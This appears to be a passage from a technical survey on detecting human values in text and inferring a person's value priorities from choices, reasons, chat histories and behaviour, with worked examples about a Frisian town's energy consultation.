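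A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. It turns a sentence into numbers, calculates a probability for each value, and applies a threshold to turn each probability into a yes or no. It can pick up indirect wording, but it may also learn phrasing peculiar to its training texts.

A large language model can do without labelled examples. The user gives it the list and the text and asks which values apply, which is convenient for a list that a town drew up last week. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, found that it works much better to ask about all the values at once than about one at a time. For authority, the F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.43. F1 combines precision P, the share of the system's labels that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct labels that it finds:

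F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A perfect system scores 1. Asking the model about one value at a time also worked better when the prompt included its answers for the other values. The values seem to help define each other, much as a person can more easily decide whether a remark is about loyalty after considering whether it is about authority.

### How accurate current systems are

For years, researchers tested their systems on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, labelled by trained annotators. The ValueEval competitions later tested systems on Schwartz's values. The 2024 edition used 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, which experts had labelled with his 19 narrower values. It scored entries by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the values, so a rare value such as humility counted as much as a common one. The best entries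 using the English translation scored 0.28, while two using the original texts in nine languages scored 0.35 and 0.39.

Recent scores on the English test sentences are only slightly higher. Yeste and Rosso (2026) reached 0.335 in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* by averaging three classifiers and tuning the threshold. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), they compared trained classifiers with three prompted language models of 12 to 123 billion parameters. They also prompted one of those models in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026).

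| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One trained classifier with the default threshold | 0.282 |
| The same classifier with a tuned threshold | 0.317 |
| Average of three trained classifiers with a tuned threshold | 0.335 |
| A newer classifier that also reads the rest of the document and notes on values | 0.314 |
| Prompted language models, best result in each of two studies | 0.241 and 0.243 |

The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage, because the classifiers had trained on nearly 45,000 sentences from the same collection, whereas the language models had seen no examples and were well behind the best models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues got the opposite result on unfamiliar kinds of text. They compared prompting GPT-4o-mini with using Mformer, a set of classifiers trained on tweets, news and Reddit comments. Mformer was better on the kinds of text it had trained on, but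 the prompted model was better in nearly every comparison on four new collections, which included moral rules of thumb and debate arguments. Training GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 labelled examples did not consistently improve on prompting it on those collections. A town with thousands of labelled comments from earlier consultations on the same subject should therefore train a classifier, while one with a new list of values should start by prompting.

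Yeste and Rosso found that providing the full document around a sentence raised the scores of trained classifiers by 0.025 to 0.038, but did not consistently help language models and made some of them worse. Short notes about the values helped more reliably. The researchers wrote 58 notes, and adding the two closest in meaning to the input improved the average score of every model they tested. When they added two random notes instead, the trained classifier gained almost as much, presumably because it had learned from the whole set during training, but the language model gained clearly only from relevant notes.

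Even relevant notes can lead to labelling errors. In one article, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to keep up its standard of living. Given the full article and notes on societal security, the classifier correctly changed the label for this argument from caring to societal security. But it also added societal security to a sentence in the same article about handling irregular arrivals better, which the experts had labelled only as conformity to rules. It had labelled the sentence by the article's topic rather than by the value the sentence expressed. The same error could easily occur in an energy consultation, where nearly every comment mentions nature but not everyone who mentions it wants to protect it.

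### Counting values across many texts

A municipality may care less about any one comment than about how often each value comes up. These totals depend heavily on the threshold, the score a text must reach for the classifier to assign a label. In their study of classifiers as measuring instruments, Yeste and Rosso found that the default threshold produced 39% too few labels and the one tuned for macro-F1 produced 28% too many. They then set a separate threshold for each value so that the classifier assigned it as often as experts had on a separate set of texts. This brought the total within 1%, and macro-F1 stayed the same.

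Differences between groups can still come out wrong. Suppose that 14% of comments from one village and 6% from another express concern for landscape. A classifier finds half of these comments and wrongly labels 5% of the others. In the first village, it labels 7% of all comments correctly and 4.3% by mistake, or 11.3% in total. In the second, the figures are 3% and 4.7%, or 7.7% in total. The real difference of 8 percentage points has shrunk to 3.6. In general, if the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups,

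measured difference = (share of real cases found − share of other texts wrongly labelled) × real difference

which here is (0.50 − 0.05) × 8 = 3.6. Dividing by 0.45 would undo the damage, but only if the error rates really are the same. In Yeste and Rosso's data they were not, and corrections that assumed they were exaggerated the differences between manifestos and news by up to 3.9 times. It worked better to have people label some documents from each group and correct the classifier's estimate by its average error on them. About 20 documents per group were enough to improve on plain counts for the clearest differences.

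### Which values models confuse

An error does less harm if the system picks a closely related value. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked them to rank the three best-fitting values for each text. The first choice was right 68% of the time, and the right value was among the three 89% of the time. About half of the errors confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as expected from the models' general tendency to choose certain labels.

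Some confusions went mostly one way.

| Value in the text | Value the models chose instead | How often | The reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Universalism concerns the welfare of everyone, and benevolence the welfare of people close to oneself. If a resident writes that tenants should have the same access to solar power as homeowners, a model that mistakes universalism for benevolence would record her demand for equality as kindness to her neighbours. Across all the texts, the models also overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

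Models differed a great deal. Gemma-4-26B was right 86% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mislabelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Errors were not noticeably more similar within a model family than between families, so a developer has to test the specific model she plans to use. Results on real comments will probably be worse, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which two other models had agreed about the value, which favours clear cases.

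Since so many errors are between neighbouring values, researchers have tried building Schwartz's circle into the software. One way is to assign a sentence to a broad group of values first, then choose only within that group. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) warns that a mistake in the first step then rules out the right answer. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso tried gentler methods. They first trained a classifier with larger penalties for errors further from the correct value on the circle. The small improvement was no greater than with the values in random order, so it did not come from Schwartz's theory.

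Their second method leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its answers afterwards. It chooses the set of labels with the highest score:

score of a set = sum of the labels' margins + a small bonus for neighbouring pairs − 0.2 for each opposing pair

A label's margin is the log-odds of its probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), minus the log-odds of its threshold. Suppose the classifier gives a sentence a high probability of expressing dominance. It also gives the sentence a probability of 0.30 of expressing concern for all people, which is on the far side of the circle and has a threshold of 0.28. The second label's margin is 0.10, less than the penalty of 0.2, so the method drops the label. At a probability of 0.40, the margin would be 0.54 and the method would keep it.

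The method changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences and made them fit the circle better, which a random order of the values did not achieve. Macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.293 to 0.294, as expected, because Yeste and Rosso had chosen settings that would preserve it. The labels became more consistent with the theory, but that may not always be useful to an agent. A resident who would like to run her own supply but fears blackouts expresses both self-direction and security, which are on roughly opposite sides of the circle. Her agent needs both labels to take account of the conflict, and a penalty on opposing pairs could remove one of them.

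### Readers who see different values

All these scores treat the human labels as correct. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of the 19 values. The raters first had to complete training and pass a short test. One post said that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed widely about humility, with some reading the post as a reminder not to be too sure about other people.

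Across 5,211 posts, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20, where 1 means they put the 19 values in the same order. Epstein and colleagues consider this a harsh measure, because most values get a zero for most posts and one small change can change the order. Still, carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because for eight of the values, how strongly readers held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

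The experts who labelled the ValueEval sentences also agreed only moderately. Before a final review, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Each language had its own team, and the French and English teams found a value in 30% of sentences, while the Hebrew team found one in 86%. French and Hebrew writers may differ, but probably not enough to explain that gap.

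Anyone who claims that a system recognises values accurately should say whose labels it has to match. Epstein and colleagues compared several candidates by their average rank correlation with one person's ratings.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no training on the task | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of all the other raters | 0.260 |
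| GPT-4o trained on posts whose raters agreed most | 0.294 |
| The trained model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

For the last row, each person answered 25 extra questions about posts on which readers tend to differ, and another model used the answers to predict that person's ratings. Disagreement among people evidently does not limit how accurate software can be, because a model can predict the average reader's ratings better than most individual readers can. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), for example, reports a typical error of 1.45 for a language model and 1.74 for a human annotator.

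But the average reader may misunderstand a post, and none of these comparisons included the writers' own accounts of what they had meant. Most people's reading is a reasonable standard for a council that treats comments as public statements. Anke's agent, however, has to infer what Anke herself cares about, and six strangers who agree about her comment may all be wrong. It can check only by showing her the labels, which is practical for ten comments from one person but not for three thousand from a town.

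### Signs that something has gone wrong

A value missing from the list is the hardest error to notice, because software can't assign a label it doesn't have. Moral foundations theory did not originally include liberty, so a system that uses the original list has to leave an objection to compulsory vaccination unlabelled or put it under another value, perhaps authority. A value may be missing if a group of texts clearly argue for something but get no label, or if annotators give the same text different labels because none of them fits. A large share of unlabelled texts is weak evidence of a missing value, since about half of the ValueEval sentences express no value. Somebody has to read the unlabelled texts, and Axies' distance measure could help by finding those furthest from every value on the list.

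Once someone notices that a value is missing, it is easy to add with a language model. Chen and colleagues added liberty to their prompt, and GPT-4o-mini recognised it in a set of short moral scenarios with an F1 of 0.97. A trained classifier would first need new labelled examples.

When two values overlap, annotators give the same texts both labels or disagree about which one applies. Liscio and colleagues' raters scored conformity and tradition only 1.67 out of 5 for how distinguishable they were, and scored more than a fifth of the pairs of energy values below 3. Questionnaires have the same problem. When Chen and colleagues had a language model check a 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, it linked 17 items to more than one value. For example, it linked an item about curiosity, meant to measure self-direction, to stimulation as well. Overlap later distorts the inferred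 priorities. If a list contains both sustainability and care for nature, a resident's single concern may be counted twice, or split between them so that neither looks important.

Merging two values is often the right solution when each is mistaken for the other, as with stimulation and hedonism. When only one is mistaken for the other, as with universalism and benevolence, merging them would hide a real difference. It is better to first try defining the neglected value more precisely, with a few examples.

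A classifier applied to a new kind of text can keep a respectable overall score while missing nearly every instance of some values. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) calls this use cross-domain prediction, and calls prediction on the same kind of text within-domain. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) points out that earlier cross-domain tests had only moved between the seven topics of the Twitter corpus. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, trained classifiers on tweets and tested them on Reddit comments. The overall F1 of one classifier fell only from 0.77 to 0.62, but its recall fell from 0.54 to 0.04 for care and from 0.53 to 0.03 for loyalty. It labelled nearly every comment as non-moral,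 which was correct for most of them. A classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Twitter lost much less.

The change of platform may not explain all of this. The Twitter annotators labelled harm separately from care, and Naranbat and colleagues left out labels that the two collections did not share. Their classifier may therefore never have learned that a complaint about cruelty is also about care. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) lists many such differences between collections, including topics, annotators and annotation instructions.

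If a classifier trained on the 2020 consultation in Anke's town is applied to comments about the solar field, a sudden rise in comments labelled with no value would be a warning sign. It would more likely mean that residents are using words absent from the training data than that they have become less principled. To find out, someone at the municipality should label a sample of the new comments by hand and check recall for each value separately, because the average could hide the same collapse that Naranbat and colleagues found.

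## Estimating one person's priorities from choices and reasons

Once someone has labelled the residents' reasons, Anke's town has two records for each person who gave reasons: how they divided their 100 points, and which values their reasons express. Liscio and colleagues used the Súdwest-Fryslân survey to compare five ways of turning these records into a ranking of values. The values were cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Leadership here means that somebody, often the municipality, takes charge of the energy system.

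Four annotators originally found 18 values in the reasons. Liscio and colleagues kept only the five most frequent to make the demonstration easier to follow. The 13 they dropped account for slightly more than half of all the labels. One of the dropped values was the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, so the rankings can't show how much anyone cares about it.

### What the points reveal

To link values to policies, Liscio and colleagues use a value-option matrix, a table with a row for each value and a column for each policy. A cell contains 1 if the value is relevant to the policy and 0 if it isn't. They counted how often residents mentioned each value when explaining why they chose each policy, and entered 1 if the count was at least 20.

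| Value | Municipality takes the lead | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Large-scale generation | Storage | Major supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
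| Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

The choices-only method scores each value by adding up the points a person gave to the policies linked to it. Suppose Anke's neighbour Jelle divides his points as 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20, in the order of the columns. Leadership is linked to the first three policies, so it scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. Jelle's estimated ranking is cost-effectiveness (100), cooperation (80), landscape (70), leadership (60) and self-determination (30).

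But cost-effectiveness is linked to every policy, so it scores 100 for everybody, and nobody can rank another value above it, however they divide their points. A stricter threshold of 50 mentions would not have changed this, because the lowest count in its row is 58.

The matrix also leaves much of the evidence unused. The first two policies are linked to all five values, so points given to them raise every score equally and don't affect the order of the values. On average, residents gave these two policies more than half of their points. Anke gave most of hers to home generation, and those points have no effect on how this method ranks her values.

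The matrix also rules out some rankings. Leadership can never rank above cooperation, because cooperation is linked to all the same policies plus one more. Self-determination can never rank above landscape for the same reason. Including the four pairs that involve cost-effectiveness, the matrix settles six of the ten possible comparisons, apart from ties, before anyone assigns points.

Reducing the counts to ones and zeros causes part of the problem. Residents mentioned landscape 269 times when explaining large-scale generation and 29 times when explaining home generation, yet both cells contain a 1. Liscio and colleagues suggest trying other kinds of matrix, and a simple one would keep the proportions. Of the labels on reasons for home generation, 52% are for self-determination, 22% for cooperation and 5% for landscape. Someone who gave all 100 points to home generation would then score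 52 for self-determination and 5 for landscape, instead of 100 for each.

That seems more sensible, but it describes the average supporter of home generation, and Anke may be one of the few who chose it to protect the horizon. Any matrix built this way attributes other people's reasons to her, so the agent needs her own reasons to do better.

### Letting reasons correct the choices

The reasons-only method does not use the points or the matrix. It counts how often a person's reasons mention each value and ranks the values by that count. A reason for a policy that received five points therefore counts as much as a reason for one that received sixty. Most people also write too little for the method to rank five values. Those who explained themselves averaged fewer than four reasons, and the method ties all five values for anyone who gave none.

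The other three methods start from the choices and use the reasons to adjust the result. The mildest uses the reasons to break ties. For example, someone who divides her points as 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 gets scores of 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70, so leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If any of her reasons mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, cooperation ranks higher.

The "reasons over choices" method changes the matrix itself. Suppose Jelle explains only his 30 points for the market, writing that somebody has to take charge and companies would do it faster than the council. An annotator labels this as leadership. The method finds the values that Jelle's ranking places above leadership and that he doesn't mention: cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape. It assumes that they had nothing to do with his support for the market, and sets their cells in that column to 0. Landscape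 had no link to lose, but cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose 30 points. His new scores are 70, 70, 60, 50 and 30. (The published pseudocode doesn't check whether a reason also mentions the higher-ranked value, so anyone who reuses it should add that step.)

The last method assumes that a reason applies only to the policy it explains. It is used when two reasons imply opposite rankings of the same two values. If Jelle had supported the municipality taking the lead because he valued leadership, and home generation because he valued self-determination, the first reason would suggest that leadership matters more to him and the second that self-determination does. The method would then remove self-determination from the first policy and leadership from the second. His score for leadership would fall from 60 to 40 and his score for self-determination from 30 to 20, leaving the order unchanged.

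With Jelle's single reason about the market, the five methods give these scores:

| Method | Cost-effectiveness | Landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Reasons only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons as tie-breakers | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Reasons over choices | 70 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Reasons limited to one option | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |

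Even the strongest correction moves leadership only from fourth place to third, although it is the only value Jelle has mentioned. His reason corrects only the column for the market, so his other 70 points are still interpreted using what other residents wrote.

Liscio and colleagues also ran the three adjusting methods in sequence. They began with reasons limited to one option, then applied reasons over choices, and then broke any remaining ties. For Jelle, the sequence gives the same result as reasons over choices alone.

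None of these methods adds links to the matrix, which can lead to odd results. For example, a resident might give 60 points to storage, because the villages could run a battery together, and 40 to large-scale generation without giving a reason. Her reason for choosing storage expresses cooperation, but the matrix has no link between the two. The combined method cancels the links that the higher-ranked values had to storage, and cooperation scores 0. Cost-effectiveness and landscape tie for first place with 40 points each, all from the choice she didn't explain. Cooperation comes third only because the tie-breaker puts it ahead of two other values with no points. If the method had added the missing link, cooperation would have scored 60 and come first.

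### How the estimates compared with human judgment

To find out which method worked best, Liscio and colleagues asked two evaluators who knew the survey and had experience with values to judge residents' priorities. The evaluators saw a resident's points and reasons, but not the methods' estimates. For one pair of values at a time, they decided which mattered more to that resident, whether both mattered equally, or whether there was too little information to decide. The pairs came from cases in which the methods disagreed.

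The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in more than a quarter of them. Both gave a judgment on 269 comparisons but agreed on only 122 of these, or 45%. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247.

On those 122 comparisons, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the choices-only method did. The reasons-over-choices method also did well, and the reasons-only method came close to the combined method. The method that used reasons limited to one option did slightly worse than the choices-only method.

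The factor of 2.64 probably overstates what reasons contribute. The choices-only method was a weak baseline because it had to rank cost-effectiveness first for everyone. The evaluators had also read the same reasons that the better methods used. If a resident writes that somebody must take charge, both a reader and a method that counts leadership labels are likely to rank leadership higher. The comparison shows that these methods come closer to what an informed reader would conclude, but not whether the residents would have agreed, since nobody asked them. Two informed readers disagreed about more than half of the pairs, so any complete ranking of one person's five values is likely to contain mistakes.

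The choice of method would also matter to the council. Averaged over residents, leadership ranks first when the ranking uses only reasons, but ties for last with self-determination when it uses only choices. Part of this difference arises because leadership can never rank above cooperation under the matrix. The wording of the survey may explain some of the rest. Three quarters of the leadership labels belong to reasons for the policy in which the municipality takes the lead, and residents may have just repeated that policy's title.

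For a town with similar data, the reasons-only method is a good starting point for people who wrote several reasons, since it is simple and did nearly as well as any other method. For people who wrote one or two, the combined method at least uses their points. For those who wrote none, reporting that their priorities are unknown would be more honest than publishing a ranking that the matrix mostly determines in advance.

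### Asking about the largest conflicts first

The resident's choices and reasons can conflict because the classifier mislabelled a reason, because he associates a policy with different values from those in the matrix, or because he doesn't act on the values he professes. An agent can ask him which explanation is right. Not everyone will answer, though, so the agent has to decide whom to ask first. Liscio and colleagues propose starting with the people whose ranking based only on choices differs most from their ranking based only on reasons.

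They measure this with the Kemeny distance. For each pair of values j and k, let x be 1 if the first ranking puts j above k, −1 if it puts k above j, and 0 if the two are tied. Let y be the same for the second ranking. The distance is then

d = ½ × the sum of |x − y| over all ordered pairs

Each pair of values adds 2 to the distance between two rankings if the rankings put them in opposite orders, 1 if only one ranking ties them, and 0 otherwise. Five values form ten pairs, so the distance ranges from 0 to 20.

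Jelle's choices rank three values above leadership, but his one reason ranks leadership first. These three reversals add 6 to his distance. His choices also rank the other four values, which his reason leaves tied, and this adds 1 for each of six pairs, bringing his total to 12. Another resident with the same points might write more, giving reasons that rank leadership first and the other values in the same order as her choices. She would contradict herself on the same three pairs, but her distance would be only 6, so the measure makes Jelle look twice as inconsistent because he wrote less.

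Liscio and colleagues tested the strategy in a simulation, using annotators' existing labels in place of residents' answers. They first trained the classifier on labelled reasons from 10% of the participants. In each round, the strategy chose another 5% of participants, and the researchers retrained the classifier with those participants' labelled reasons added. They compared the strategy with choosing participants at random and with uncertainty sampling, a standard technique that selects the texts whose labels the classifier predicts with the least confidence.

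All three approaches improved the classifier at about the same pace. After training on roughly 30% of the reasons, it was nearly as accurate as one trained on all of them. The estimated rankings also improved at a similar pace, although uncertainty sampling was slightly behind at around 15%.

Liscio and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the quality of the rankings depended mostly on how many reasons the classifier labelled correctly, and in such a small collection almost any sample trained it equally well. Second, large distances were common, averaging 8.0, so a large distance may not identify an especially informative person. They also noticed that the strategy tended to pick people who had written fewer reasons than average, as one would expect from Jelle's score. Counting only reversed pairs would remove this tendency, but nobody seems to have tried it on these data.

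The simulation measured whether questioning some residents improved the estimates for others, which is what a municipality needs. Anke's agent has a different reason to ask her about a conflict, because her answer would improve its estimate of her own priorities. Answering might also lead her to reconsider her choice. The simulation could not measure either benefit because it did not actually question anyone.

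Labelling errors changed the rankings only slightly. The classifier's micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all five values, was 0.64, but the average distance between rankings based on its labels and those based on human labels was 1.88, about the effect of reversing one pair. The classifier had been trained on the same reasons it labelled, so the effect would probably be larger with new ones.

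### Profiles written by language models

A large language model can estimate someone's values without a matrix or a fixed list. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) give a model some of a person's past answers and ask it to list the values or beliefs that the person may hold. The prompt allows speculation as long as the list is exhaustive. A second model, trained on other people's answers, uses this list, or value profile, to predict the person's answer to a new question. The researchers compare the prediction with the person's real answer.

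The profiles are looser than the value systems in the energy survey. They have no weights or order, and many of the entries are not values. For example, one profile for people who rated the toxicity of chatbot conversations includes "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity".

The table shows the percentage of new answers that the second model predicted correctly, depending on the information it was given about the person. It uses the profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the three models tested. The last column shows the second model's accuracy when it was given up to 32 past answers directly, or up to 16 in the toxicity task.

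| Task | Nothing | Demographics | Value profile | Past answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American opinion survey | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| Judging hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Judging toxicity in chatbot conversations | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |

A profile always helped, but never as much as the answers behind it. To measure how much of their information it retains, Sorensen and colleagues use the model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person actually chose. In the opinion survey, the loss was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with a profile and 0.829 with past answers. The profile therefore retained

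(0.987 − 0.870) / (0.987 − 0.829) = 0.117 / 0.158, or about 74%

of the useful information. The figures for the other two tasks were 76% and 71%. A fourth large collection reached 94%, but there each "person" was a single value, right or duty, such as autonomy, and not a human being. The 94% therefore says little about real people, who hold many values at once.

In the opinion survey, much of what a profile captures seems to be political affiliation. Predictions from a respondent's stated ideology alone were 59.2% accurate, only 1.1 points below those from a full profile. Sorensen and colleagues also replaced the thousands of individual profiles with eight shared ones and gave each respondent the one that fitted best. Accuracy was 60.8%, no lower than with individual profiles. One shared profile fitted almost only self-described conservatives, and another mostly liberals. An agent with such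 a profile of Anke would be good at guessing the views of people who vote like her, but would miss whatever sets her apart from them.

The results were more encouraging in the other two tasks, where profiles added about four points and demographics barely helped. In the hate speech task, individual profiles also did better than eight shared ones, which reached 73.1%. People's tolerance for rude language apparently varies in ways that their age, gender and education do not predict.

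Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values may explain the same answers, in which case the model may pick one arbitrarily. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same ambiguity, which is hard to notice in a fluent profile. A poor profile can also be worse than none. Accuracy on the toxicity task fell to 69.9% when a smaller model wrote the profiles. Newer models may write better profiles than the ones in this study, which are several generations old, but they can't recover a distinction that is missing from the person's answers. The researchers did not ask people whether they recognised themselves in their profiles.

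### Inferring values from conversation

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, showed participants the results. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a chatbot about their daily lives for up to seven weeks. A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to Schwartz's 57-item portrait questionnaire, which the participants also filled in themselves.

On average, the model gave the participant's exact answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that always answered 4 would be within one point of everyone who answered 3, 4 or 5. Quadratic weighted kappa is a better measure because it corrects for chance and penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. Results for five of the 19 values show how much the two measures can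 differ.

| Value | Exactly right | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Power through wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Freedom of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For freedom of thought, the model's estimates were close to correct for most people but showed almost nothing about who valued it more and who valued it less. The model presumably gave nearly everyone a high score, which was right for most of them. For humility, its estimates were further off on average but distinguished between people much better. An agent that has to serve one person needs estimates that show how that person differs from others.

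The participants' comments show where many of the errors came from. One man rated national security 5 out of 6 but had never discussed it with the chatbot. The model gave it 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. When he read this, he began to agree. Another participant got a low score for wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. A third had talked about feeling embarrassed to exist, so the model inferred that she cared a great deal about her public image, although she said she didn't really care what others thought.

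The first of these errors is especially likely in ordinary conversation. Scheffler's argument supports treating silence about a value as evidence only when someone is deliberating about a decision to which that value is relevant. If Anke never mentions the landscape while discussing her washing machine, her agent should record her view of the landscape as unknown.

In a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers. Some of the other five said they had misread questions or avoided strong answers, so the questionnaire is not a perfect standard either. Agreement after reading the model's explanation is also weak evidence, as shown by the man who talked himself out of caring about national security. It is safer to ask people for their view before showing them the estimate.

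Yun and colleagues also had a model answer new questions in each participant's place, for example about the responsibilities of the wealthy. Participants rated how much the answers sounded like them, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Answers averaged 77 when based on the chats, 73 when based only on the 19 questionnaire scores, and 51 when based on random values. The ratings reflected style as well as content, and the chats had an advantage because they showed each person's tone. The questionnaire, which takes a few minutes, therefore seems to have been nearly as informative about values as weeks of conversation.

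### A person or a type

A digital twin is a model that predicts someone's answers from their earlier ones. Most tests of digital twins cover opinions, personality or purchases as well as values, but they still show how much a model can learn about one person. A twin's accuracy depends partly on how consistent the person is. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project that allowed for this by dividing a model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If Anke repeats 75% of her answers and the model predicts 60% of them, it scores 0.80. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, models that had read an interview with each person scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for models that knew only people's demographics.

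Other tests found smaller gains. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins given a rich record of each person were only slightly more accurate than twins given demographics alone. The richer twins' answers were also closer to the demographic twins' answers than to the real people's. Given a long record of Anke's views, such a twin would still answer much as it would for any Frisian woman of her age. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which predicted personality from people's writing, found that models with a low average error often made predictions close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

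The way a person's record is presented to a model somewhat affects how accurately it predicts their answers. Twin-2K-500, a collection of survey answers from 2,058 people, lets researchers give a model most of a person's answers and test it on the rest. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full transcript with a learned representation that links new questions to the earlier answers relevant to them. The share of answers that GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, predicted exactly rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) found a modest gain from organising the answers into separate profiles. If these results carry over to values, Anke's agent should select the answers relevant to energy instead of loading her whole record.

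Reproducing value patterns across a population is easier than estimating one person's priorities, and is weaker evidence that a model can infer what an individual values. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told language models to act as people with a particular dominant value, and reproduced the relationships between values found in human samples with correlations of around 0.8. But a model can know that people who prize tradition tend to care less about novelty without knowing whether Anke is one of them. A model's ability to follow a profile it has been given is also not evidence that it can infer one. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapt a model's advice to people's questionnaire scores and say that predicting their choices is not the goal.

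Anke's agent can test her profile by setting aside some of her past answers and predicting them twice, once from the profile and once from her age, village and politics. If the profile does no better, the agent has learned only what people like Anke tend to want, and it should ask her before it votes on the solar field.

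## Learning from behaviour what values mean and how they are weighed

A vote on the solar field is a single decision. Suppose Anke's agent also runs the battery in her house. Every hour it can store the power from her roof, use it or sell it, and each decision affects later ones, because power sold at noon can't be used in the evening. The energy survey linked values to six policies with a small table, but a table for the battery would need an entry for every action in every situation, and nobody is likely to write that by hand. The agent therefore has to learn both the grounding and Anke's weights from behaviour.

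### A reward for each value

Researchers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. For the battery, one state might be noon on a sunny day with a full charge. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one day of running the battery.

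In their 2026 work on single agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replace the single reward with a vector that has one entry for each value:

R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), R₂(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a))

Each entry in the vector is the alignment score of action a in state s for one value. Adding up a value's entries along a trajectory gives the trajectory's alignment with that value. A weighted sum using the person's weights then combines the vector's entries into one reward, the same way it scores single options.

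Here are two ways to spend a day with a full battery, with invented scores.

| Plan | Self-determination | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at noon, then buy power in the evening | 0 − 4 = −4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Wait at noon, then use the stored power in the evening | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

If Anke's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, waiting scores 1.7 and selling scores −2.2, so waiting is better. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, selling is better, with 1.4 to waiting's 1.1. An observer who saw only what she did at noon might think she was turning down money for nothing, because the benefit to self-determination comes hours later.

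### Working backwards from behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make someone's observed behaviour the best policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the technique alongside its counterpart in economics. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the amount of power bought. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the best policy under them produces the same average total for each feature as the person's behaviour.

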